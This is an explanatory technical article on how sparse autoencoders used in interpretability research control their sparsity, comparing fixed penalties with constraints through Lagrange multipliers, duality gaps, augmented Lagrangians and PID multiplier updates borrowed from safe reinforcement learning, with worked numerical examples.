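# Penalties and constraints for controlling sparsity in sparse autoencoders, and their effect on the features learned

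## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its sparsity has to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to copy the internal activity of a larger one while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. Its single hidden layer is usually much wider than the activity it copies. If training goes well, each hidden unit responds to one recognisable thing in the input, such as French text or a particular bridge, and researchers can use the short list of active units to see what the larger network is representing at that moment. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

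Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how many units should be active for each input. The need for this choice comes from how neural networks seem to store information.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small open models including Pythia-70M, in which each activation has 512 entries. One can picture such an activation as a point in 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

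The entries taken singly are hard to make sense of. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for meaning in directions through the space instead. A *feature* is a concept that the studied model represents, and according to the linear representation hypothesis each feature has its own direction, with an activation being roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

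$$x \approx a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present (zero if it is absent). In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

The hypothesis has good support for many features and probably fails for some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. Against the strong version it cites the days of the week, which several language models seem to arrange in a circle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that several ordinary directions squeezed into one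 layer could also produce a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how it is described. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my piece" from "your piece" with 99%. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are linear, and can be expected to work only where that holds.

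A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent more concepts than that. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that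 a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if each one must be retrievable by a linear readout.

Rarity matters here because overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number $h = a_1 - a_2$. A positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand. The readout has to be nonlinear, though, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

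### The encoder, the decoder and an example by hand

Superposition leaves the researcher with a puzzle in reverse. The activation is known, and the task is to find which few of many thousands of directions went into it. As Bricken and colleagues note, this means working out a long list of numbers from a short one, which would be hopeless if the long list were not mostly zeros. Even with the zeros, an exact solution is computationally intractable in general, and in a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand either. An SAE learns an approximate answer to both problems at once. In the standard form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

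$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight matrix, adds a bias to each result, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets many of the results to zero. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The result, $z$, has many more entries than $x$. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{dec}$ by the corresponding entry in $z$, sums the columns, and adds a final bias to give the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ averaged over many activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and the SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 hidden units for a layer of 512 neurons.

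Each hidden unit, together with its encoder and decoder directions, is a *latent*. The *dictionary* is the full set of decoder directions. Earlier papers often used "feature" for both the hidden unit and the concept it is supposed to capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept, which is useful because a latent may capture a feature, part of one, or a blend of several. The number of latents also need not equal the number of features. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million ever became active.

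*L0* is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. *L1* is the sum of their activation sizes.

A case small enough for pencil and paper uses three features in two dimensions, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues saw in their trained networks. The three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

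Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and has all its biases at zero. Suppose also that the first feature is present with strength 2 and the others are absent, so $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder multiplies the entries of $x$ by the matching entries of each direction and adds the products, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder then computes $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which reconstructs $x$ perfectly. The L0 of $z$ is 1 and its L1 is 2.

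### Why reconstruction alone gives no reason to be sparse

The same three directions add up to zero, so raising all three latents by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. A very different encoder can therefore use the same dictionary. If we shrink the encoder's weights to two thirds of their size and give every latent a bias of 2, the latents for $x = (2, 0)$ become 3.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the decoder again returns $(2, 0)$.

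This second encoder rebuilds every activation of length less than 3 perfectly, with all three latents on each time. The first encoder does worse, for example when features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1. The activation is then $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the first encoder gives each of the two latents a value of 0.5, so the decoder recovers only half the activation.

| Features present | Encoder | Latents | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
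|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, strength 2 | No bias | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature 1, strength 2 | Bias of 2 | 3.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, strength 1 | No bias | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Features 1 and 2, strength 1 | Bias of 2 | 2.33, 2.33, 1.33 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The second encoder has the lower reconstruction error, even though it activates the same latents for every input, so knowing which latents are active identifies nothing. A real SAE has far more latents than the activation has dimensions, so it has more ways to represent the same activation. The ReLU does not rule these out. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that it removes negative values but leaves any number of small positive ones.

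Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with and without a sparsity penalty. They gave the model Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" and edited its activations, one latent at a time, to make it predict a different name. This took fewer edits with sparse dictionaries than with principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. A dictionary trained only for reconstruction had no such advantage. In the same experiment, dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately.

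Sparsity alone would be no better as a goal, because an SAE that leaves every latent at zero is as sparse as possible and reconstructs nothing. The reconstruction term, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, keeps the encoder from inventing sparse labels that lose the original activation. Trainers who want both goals in a single loss add them together:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

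$S(z)$ measures how active the latents are, and the *sparsity coefficient* λ is its weight. If $S$ is L1, the input with two features in the table has a loss of 0.25 + λ under the first encoder and 6λ under the second, so the sparser code has the lower loss on that input only when λ is above 0.05.

### Why L0 cannot simply be minimised

Although the aim is to have few active latents, L0 is hard to use directly in that loss because of how gradient descent works. It calculates whether a tiny change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. But most tiny changes don't affect L0. If the first latent in the example drops from 2 to 1.9, one latent is still active and L0 is still 1. L0 changes only when a latent reaches zero, and then it jumps. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states formally that L0 is neither continuous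 nor differentiable, which makes it unsuitable for standard gradient methods. Louizos (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced the same problem before SAEs, when trying to remove weights from networks. The solution was to attach random on–off gates to the weights and minimise the *expected* count, which does change smoothly.

L1 became the usual substitute for L0. When the latent falls from 2 to 1.9, L1 falls by 0.1, so its gradient pushes every active latent towards zero. But L1 penalises the size of activations as well as their number, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this harms reconstruction. L1 can also fall without any gain in sparsity. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to L1. Training usually prevents this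 by holding every decoder direction at length 1, as in the example above. Later designs drop L1 and either approximate a gradient for L0 or build the sparsity limit into the activation function.

### Who sets the number, and how

Published SAEs differ widely in sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150 for selected layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, in widths from about 16,000 latents to a million. Google's download page for one of these sets, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends the middle band, an L0 of 30 to 60, for most tasks. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses L0s of 80 and 160 for a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The SAEs explained almost the same share of the activations' variance at both levels, while the language model generally performed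 better on rebuilt activations at the higher L0. Such measures tend to improve as more latents are active, so a trainer cannot use them to decide how high L0 should be.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features, so L0 can't be chosen for convenience alone. They also argue that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The trainer can choose the sparsity through a *penalty* or a *constraint*. With a penalty, the trainer fixes λ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity, and accepts whatever L0 results. With a constraint, the trainer fixes the level of sparsity, and training determines any penalty strength needed to reach it.

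It is not obvious that the choice between a penalty and a constraint affects which features an SAE learns when both give the same sparsity. An SAE trained with a penalty coefficient λ that results in an L0 of 50 might learn the same features as one constrained to an L0 of 50, or it might learn different ones.

Controlling sparsity may not be enough to make dictionaries from separate training runs comparable. Two runs with the same λ can end at different values of L0. A constraint removes that difference, but others may remain. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can activate different latents while meeting the same limit on the number of active latents and the same bound on reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction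 alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions, whatever its L0.

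## Penalty and constraint: when they are the same problem and when they are not

Let $E$ be an SAE's average reconstruction error over the training data and $S$ its average sparsity measure, either L0 or L1. Both depend on the SAE's weights and biases, which $\theta$ stands for. The penalised problem is

$$\min_\theta\; E(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta)$$

and the constrained problem is

$$\min_\theta\; E(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

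The limit ε has the same units as $S$, so if $S$ is L0, an ε of 50 allows up to 50 active latents on average. λ does not appear in the constrained problem, but it is often implicit in it.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = E(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(S(\theta) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

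Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, chosen for each θ to make this expression as large as possible. If $S$ is above ε, the bracket is positive and the expression grows without limit as λ grows. If $S$ is at or below ε, the maximum is $E$, reached when the second term is zero. So choosing θ to minimise this maximum is the same as solving the constrained problem.

If λ is held fixed instead, the term −λε is constant and does not affect which θ is best, which leaves the penalised problem. The penalty can then replace the constraint only if some fixed λ leads to the constrained solution.

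Let $E^*(s)$ be the lowest error that any SAE can reach with $S \le s$. Solving the penalised problem amounts to choosing the $s$ that minimises $E^*(s) + \lambda s$. Where this curve is smooth, its slope at the minimum is zero, so

$$\lambda = -\frac{dE^*}{ds}$$

The multiplier λ is therefore the amount by which the error falls per extra unit of activity. If λ is 0.01 at an L0 of 50, allowing one more active latent on average would reduce the error by about 0.01.

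We can check this with a single latent. Suppose the activation is $(2, 0)$, the latent's direction is $(1, 0)$, and $S$ is L1. If the latent takes the value $z$, the error is $(2 - z)^2$ and the L1 is $z$. The penalised loss $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives $z = 1.5$ and an error of 0.25. Minimising the error under the constraint $z \le 1.5$ gives the same answer. Loosening the limit to 1.6 lowers the error by 0.09, to 0.16. That is a reduction of 0.9 per unit of L1, which is close to the λ of 1.

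This agreement holds for convex problems in general. In a convex problem, an equal blend of any two solutions has an error no higher than the average of their errors, and likewise for activity. Each extra unit of activity therefore reduces the error by no more than the previous one did, and each limit has a matching λ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, state the result formally: if the constrained problem is convex and has an optimal multiplier, its solution also minimises the penalised loss with λ set to that multiplier. It may not be the only minimiser, since one λ fits every point on a straight stretch of the curve.

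Finding the latents' values for a fixed dictionary under an L1 penalty is a convex problem. Training a whole SAE is not, because the decoder's weights multiply values that depend on the encoder's weights. L0 isn't convex even with a fixed dictionary. The codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have an L0 of 1, but their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has an L0 of 2.

### A solution that no penalty selects

Suppose that only three SAEs are attainable, with these values of L0 and error:

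| SAE | L0 | Error | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 10λ |
| B | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 20λ |
| C | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 40λ |

B has a lower loss than A only if λ is below 0.02, and a lower loss than C only if λ is above 0.03. No λ meets both conditions, so B is never the solution to the penalised problem. The solution is C when λ is below about 0.0267 and A when λ is above it. Under the constraint L0 ≤ 20, the solution is B, because C is ruled out and B is better than A.

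This happens because each extra latent reduces reconstruction error by 0.02 between A and B, but by 0.03 between B and C. If the penalty per latent is low enough to make the first ten extra latents worthwhile, the next twenty are worthwhile too.

Nikolova (2016) showed in *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm* that, for least-squares problems with an L0 penalty, critical values divide the range of λ into intervals. Within each interval, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem at one sparsity level. At a critical value, the solutions for two levels have the same penalised objective. Some levels may have no interval, as with B.

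The same thing can happen when the attainable solutions form a smooth curve. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ ε. With ε at 0.6, the answer is *x* ≈ 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75. But the penalised loss cos *x* + 0.75 sin *x* has its minimum at π/2, where the sine is 1, well above the limit. The minimum is at π/2 for any coefficient below 1 and at 0 for any coefficient above 1, so even the correct multiplier doesn't recover the constrained solution.

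Adjusting the multiplier λ automatically is not enough either. Suppose that, in the example with three SAEs, λ rises after each round of training by 0.0001 for every active latent above the limit of 20 and falls by 0.0001 for every one below it, and that training always finds the SAE with the lowest loss for the current λ. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.002 a round while the solution is C. When λ reaches 0.028, the solution becomes A, and λ falls to 0.027 and then 0.026, where the solution is C again. This cycle then repeats, with two rounds at A for every round at C, and training never finds B. Over a cycle, the average L0 is exactly 20 and the average error is 0.733.

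That average error is lower than B's 0.8. The difference, about 0.067, is the *duality gap*, which is the best error under the constraint minus the best value the Lagrangian can reach with a single λ. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, describe the same obstacle for constrained learning in general. Without convexity, the optimal multiplier may fix only an average over several solutions. This is why some earlier methods return a random mixture of models, which is of little use to someone who wants one dictionary to study.

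### Repairing the method with a quadratic term

An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a term that grows with the square of the distance from the target. With a coefficient $q$, the expression for the three SAEs becomes

$$E + \lambda\,(\text{L0} - 20) + q\,(\text{L0} - 20)^2$$

| SAE | λ = 0.0267, no quadratic term | λ = 0.0267, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.733 | 1.133 |

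B now has the lowest value and meets the target exactly, so λ stops changing. At this λ, any $q$ above about 0.00067 is enough.

In the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found that plain multiplier updates either circled the solution or got stuck at an end of the range. A damped update, which is equivalent to adding the quadratic term, recovered the right *x* at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Recent work on language models also uses the quadratic term. *ConSA* (2026) trains a model to select which parts of its attention mechanism cover the whole text and which cover only nearby words. A linear and a quadratic term together push the share of each kind to a preset target, and both coefficients adapt during training.

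Rahimi and colleagues point out that, with the repair, the quadratic coefficient needs tuning alongside the multipliers and the procedure is prone to numerical problems.

### How likely are such gaps in sparse autoencoders?

The illustration with three SAEs leaves out important variation between tokens. Because L0 is an average, an SAE can use 10 latents on one token and 40 on the next.

Suppose the dictionary is fixed and the three rows describe the options for each single input. With 100 inputs and an average limit of 20, using 40 latents on 33 inputs, 10 on 66 and 20 on the last one gives an average L0 of exactly 20 and an average error of 0.734. The best Lagrangian value is still 0.733, so the gap has shrunk from 0.067 to less than 0.001. Real inputs also differ, so they would not all switch from 40 latents to 10 at the same λ. The average L0 would then fall in many small steps as λ rises,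 and a fixed penalty could bring it close to 20.

This rests on the Shapley–Folkman theorem, that the sum of many sets is nearly convex even when the sets themselves are not. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) bounds the duality gap for optimization problems whose objective is a sum of separate terms subject to shared constraints. With one constraint, at most two terms can contribute to the gap, however many terms there are, so their contribution is negligible when averaged over a million inputs.

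Theory guarantees much less for a single input. *Approximation Bounds for Sparse Programs* (Askari, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, 2021) studies regression with at most *k* nonzero coefficients on data of rank *r*, meaning data that vary in only *r* independent directions. It shows how to turn the solution of an easier, convex version of the problem into one that has at most *k* + *r* + 2 nonzero coefficients and is at least as good as the best solution with *k*. This is useful when *r* is small, but in an SAE for 512-dimensional activations *r* can be 512, so for an L0 of 50 the guarantee would allow 564 active latents.

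The averaging argument also assumes that each input can have its own trade-off while the dictionary stays fixed. In training, all inputs share one dictionary, and the best dictionary for an L0 of 10 may be quite different from the best one for an L0 of 40. Using one dictionary for some inputs and another for the rest would require a wider SAE and a way to switch between them.

Two theoretical papers make this limitation precise. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, constraints on averages over the data leave no duality gap, even with non-convex losses, if the learner can choose among all functions. A network of finite size reintroduces a gap, which depends on how well the network can approximate those functions. Rahimi and colleagues trace the zero gap to *splicing*, the freedom to use one function on some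 inputs and another on the rest when no single input has positive probability, but an SAE of fixed width lacks this freedom.

Gaps due to single inputs should therefore hardly matter in SAEs, but a sudden reorganisation of the dictionary could still cause gaps. None of these results measures how large the gaps are in a trained SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of SAEs on artificial data, notes that the relation between λ and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. This makes it hard, but not necessarily impossible, to hit a given L0 with a fixed λ.

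Evidence from other kinds of sparsity needs care for the same reason. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with a penalty on the number of active parameters. More than 80% of the network stayed active as the penalty coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share fell suddenly to below 40%. The drop could be a gap or just a very steep curve. Either way, the penalty counts parts of the network itself, which are the same for every input, so there is no averaging over inputs to smooth the drop.

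### The same coefficient means different things at different scales

A fixed λ has another weakness, which is present even in convex problems. Suppose that one layer's activations are exactly like another's, except that every number is $c$ times as large. Multiplying all the latents by $c$ gives the equivalent solution for the larger activations. The squared error is then $c^2$ times as large, L1 is $c$ times as large, and L0 is unchanged. If λ′ is the coefficient for the larger activations, the two penalised losses become

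$$c^2E + \lambda' c\,\text{L1} = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda'}{c}\,\text{L1}\right)$$

$$c^2E + \lambda'\,\text{L0} = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda'}{c^2}\,\text{L0}\right)$$

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which solution is best. But if the activations are scaled by $c$ and the reconstruction error is squared, the trainer has to multiply an L1 coefficient by $c$ and an L0 coefficient by $c^2$ to keep the same solution.

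In the single-latent example, an L1 coefficient of 1 reduced the latent from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 25%. If the activation is ten times as large, the same coefficient reduces the latent from 20 to 19.5, a loss of only 2.5%, and a 25% loss requires a coefficient of 10. An L0 penalty keeps a latent only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. With a λ of 1, a latent that reduces the error by 0.25 is dropped, but the same latent with ten times the activation reduces it by 25 and is kept. Raising λ by the same factor of 100 restores the original decision.

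Two SAEs with the same λ can be under very different pressure to be sparse if they are trained on different layers or different models. Rescaling all activations to the same average size before training removes the differences caused by activation scale. It does not make λ fully comparable, because λ is the slope of the error curve at the chosen sparsity, which also depends on what features the data contain and how often they occur.

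A limit on L0, such as 50 active latents, does not need to change with scale because it only counts latents. This advantage comes from counting rather than from using a constraint, since a limit on L1 would also have to grow by a factor of $c$.

### The argument for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues build their case against fixed penalties from four premises.

1. Some quantities in deep learning are requirements. A model that misses the stated level is unacceptable, however well it does otherwise.
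2. Deep learning problems are usually not convex, so minimising a fixed weighted sum may miss the constrained solution or even fail to meet the limit.
3. A fixed weighted sum lets training trade the requirement away for better performance, and people find out only afterwards whether the model complies.
4. Finding a good coefficient takes repeated training runs, and a bad one defines the wrong problem. A bad learning rate, by contrast, means solving the right problem badly.

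They conclude that people who face such a requirement should start from the constrained problem and then choose a method for solving it, which need not involve multipliers. Where the problem's structure allows, they prefer to build the limit into the model itself.

The cosine example proves that the failure in the second premise can occur, but does not show how often it does. The paper's experiments are better evidence for the fourth premise. One experiment used a penalty to train a small digit classifier with a target of half its weights active. The first two runs, with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and the search took five more runs to arrive at 50.5%. The penalty therefore took seven runs to reach the target, whereas Gallego-Posada and colleagues had earlier met such targets in a single run with a constraint.

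In another experiment, a linear classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two equally common classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. Most left the probability near 50% or pushed it towards 100%, and the closest result was 75%, with a coefficient of 2.15. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them reached 70%. The multiplier typically settled at 1.83. The nearest coefficients they had tried, 1 and 2.15, gave 54% and 75%, so a fixed coefficient between them might well have worked, but it was difficult to find.

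For SAEs, the first premise is the most doubtful. An L0 of 52 instead of 50 does no harm, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences and proxies for the real goal. L0 is arguably such a proxy, since the real goal is to have latents that match features. A particular L0 becomes a requirement when researchers want to compare SAEs at equal sparsity. The argument about tuning effort holds even without the first premise, since anyone who wants a particular L0 has to search for the λ that produces it.

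Some practitioners doubt that multipliers are worth using. Bateson, Dolz and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline organs and spinal discs in medical scans, with limits on the size of each region. They considered Lagrangian methods potentially unstable and too computationally demanding for networks with millions of parameters, so they penalised the square of any violation instead. Unlike a penalty on activity itself, this penalty is zero whenever the limit holds, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. However, it does not guarantee that the limit will hold. Ramirez and colleagues found that using a multiplier increased training time by 5.2% in the probability experiment and 1.6% in the digit experiment. Instability is a more serious concern than the added training time, and much of the work on multipliers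 as feedback controllers aims to prevent it.

### Choosing the limit

The main objection to a constraint is that the trainer must choose ε instead of λ, and may have no idea what ε should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the wrong L0 produces the wrong features. If they are right, a method that reliably reaches its target L0 will still learn the wrong features when the target is wrong.

Ramirez and colleagues answer that a limit is easier to interpret than a coefficient because it sets the desired outcome in units that people understand. A limit also carries over more easily between models and datasets, whereas a coefficient has no clear meaning outside the problem it was tuned for. They concede that a penalty may be the more natural choice when no clear threshold exists.

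This is a good answer to the complaint that ε is just another setting to tune, but it doesn't tell anyone which ε to use. In some fields, the value can be estimated from data. Bateson and colleagues estimated the size of each region with a second network or from labelled scans of another type, and their method still worked well when these estimates were imprecise. But SAE researchers have no labelled activations from which to count the features in a real model.

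Another option is to let training move the limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a method called resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats ε as a first guess and allows an excess $u$ at a cost. With a quadratic cost, as in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), the version for an SAE would be

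$$\min_{\theta,\,u \ge 0}\; E(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}u^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\theta) \le \varepsilon + u$$

Loosening the limit by one more unit lowers the error by λ and adds β*u* to the penalty for loosening, so on a smooth curve the limit settles where λ = β*u*. With the three SAEs and an ε of 20, moving from B to C lowers the error by 0.6 and adds 200β to the penalty, so the limit moves to 40 if β is below 0.003 and stays at 20 otherwise.

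The method helps when the initial limit is too strict to meet without ruining the reconstruction. But someone has to choose β, which depends on the scale of the activations just as an L0 coefficient does. The method also evaluates the limit by reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to how high L0 should be.

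## Lagrange multipliers as feedback controllers in safe reinforcement learning

To hold L0 at a chosen limit, training needs a rule that moves λ to the right value without large swings. Most research on such rules comes from safe reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as one point for each moment that a robot touches a hazard. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward whose average cost per attempt, or episode, is within a limit *d*. The cost matters throughout training because a robot can damage itself or its surroundings while learning.

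### The standard update is integral control

The usual method adjusts the multiplier as in the example with three SAEs, in proportion to the violation. Here the violation is the average cost $C_k$ under the current policy minus the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(C_k - d)\big)$$

$K_I$ is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training with this simple rule can oscillate.

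λ is updated in small steps because setting it to its exact optimum for each policy would make it jump between zero and the largest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained that way would switch between ignoring the cost and ignoring the reward.

As long as λ stays above zero, the update amounts to adding up all past violations:

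$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + K_I \sum_{j<k} (C_j - d)$$

Control engineers call this *integral control*. A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input that affects it, as a thermostat does with a heater. An integral controller sets the input according to the accumulated error, so the input stops changing only when the error is zero. Its weakness is that old errors stay in the sum after the violation has ended.

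### Why the multiplier oscillates, and how to damp it

A simple model shows the effect of those old errors. Let $x$ be the violation, $C - d$, and let λ* be the multiplier at which the penalty exactly balances the pull of the reward towards higher cost. If λ is above λ*, the cost falls, and if it is below, the cost rises:

$$x' = -b\,(\lambda - \lambda^*)$$

The prime means the rate of change per training step, and $b$ is how strongly the cost responds to the multiplier. Under integral control, $\lambda' = K_I x$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

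$$x'' + bK_I\,x = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which never settles. The multiplier λ rises as long as the constraint is violated, so it peaks just as the violation ends. It is then too high, and the cost falls well below the limit before λ comes back down. The period is $2\pi/\sqrt{bK_I}$, or about 63 steps if $b = 1$ and $K_I = 0.01$.

*Proportional control* adds a term that depends only on the current violation, so that $\lambda = K_P x + K_I \int x\,dt$. The equation becomes

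$$x'' + bK_P\,x' + bK_I\,x = 0$$

The new middle term acts like friction, and the oscillation disappears once $K_P$ reaches $2\sqrt{K_I/b}$, which is 0.2 with the numbers above. Proportional control cannot replace the integral, however, because a purely proportional controller with $K_P = 0.2$ needs a lasting violation of 5 to hold λ at λ* = 1.

*Derivative control* adds $K_D x'$, which raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is below the limit. In the version used in safe reinforcement learning, this term is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows the fall. The table shows the model's predictions when the cost starts at the limit with λ at zero, $b = 1$ and λ* = 1.

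| Terms in use | $K_P$ | $K_I$ | $K_D$ | Largest violation | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | Swings by 10 either side of the limit |
| Proportional | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| Proportional and integral | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 3.7 | Settles at the limit |
| Integral and derivative | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 5 | Swings by 5 either side of the limit |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3 | 2.7 | Settles at the limit |

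The derivative term halves the overshoot by slowing the cost's approach to the limit, but without a proportional term the cost never stops oscillating.

Real training has some friction of its own. In 1987, John Platt and Alan Barr analysed a neural system that minimises an objective $f$ subject to $g = 0$, with a multiplier that integrates $g$. Its weights θ obey

$$\theta'' + A\,\theta' + K_I\,g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

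The matrix $A$ measures the combined curvature of the objective and the constraint. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning that this curvature is upward in every direction, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way. The frictionless model is the case with no curvature.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, extended this analysis. They showed that a proportional term adds $K_P \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, which can only increase the damping. They present this as an improvement on the quadratic term of an augmented Lagrangian, which has a similar damping effect but also adds a second curvature term that may be harmful. In the idealised equations, though, the two methods are the same. The gradient of $\tfrac{c}{2}g^2$ is $c\,g\,\nabla g$, which is also what raising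 λ by $c\,g$ produces, and the λ in their matrix $A$ already includes the proportional part. Proportional control can therefore be understood as the quadratic repair for non-convex problems, applied through the multiplier. In practice, applying it this way lets a trainer smooth or delay the measured violation before it affects λ.

### The PID Lagrangian method

Stooke and colleagues combined the three terms into a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry. At each update, the method computes

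$$\Delta = C_k - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta), \qquad D = \max(0,\ C_k - C_{k-1})$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D)$$

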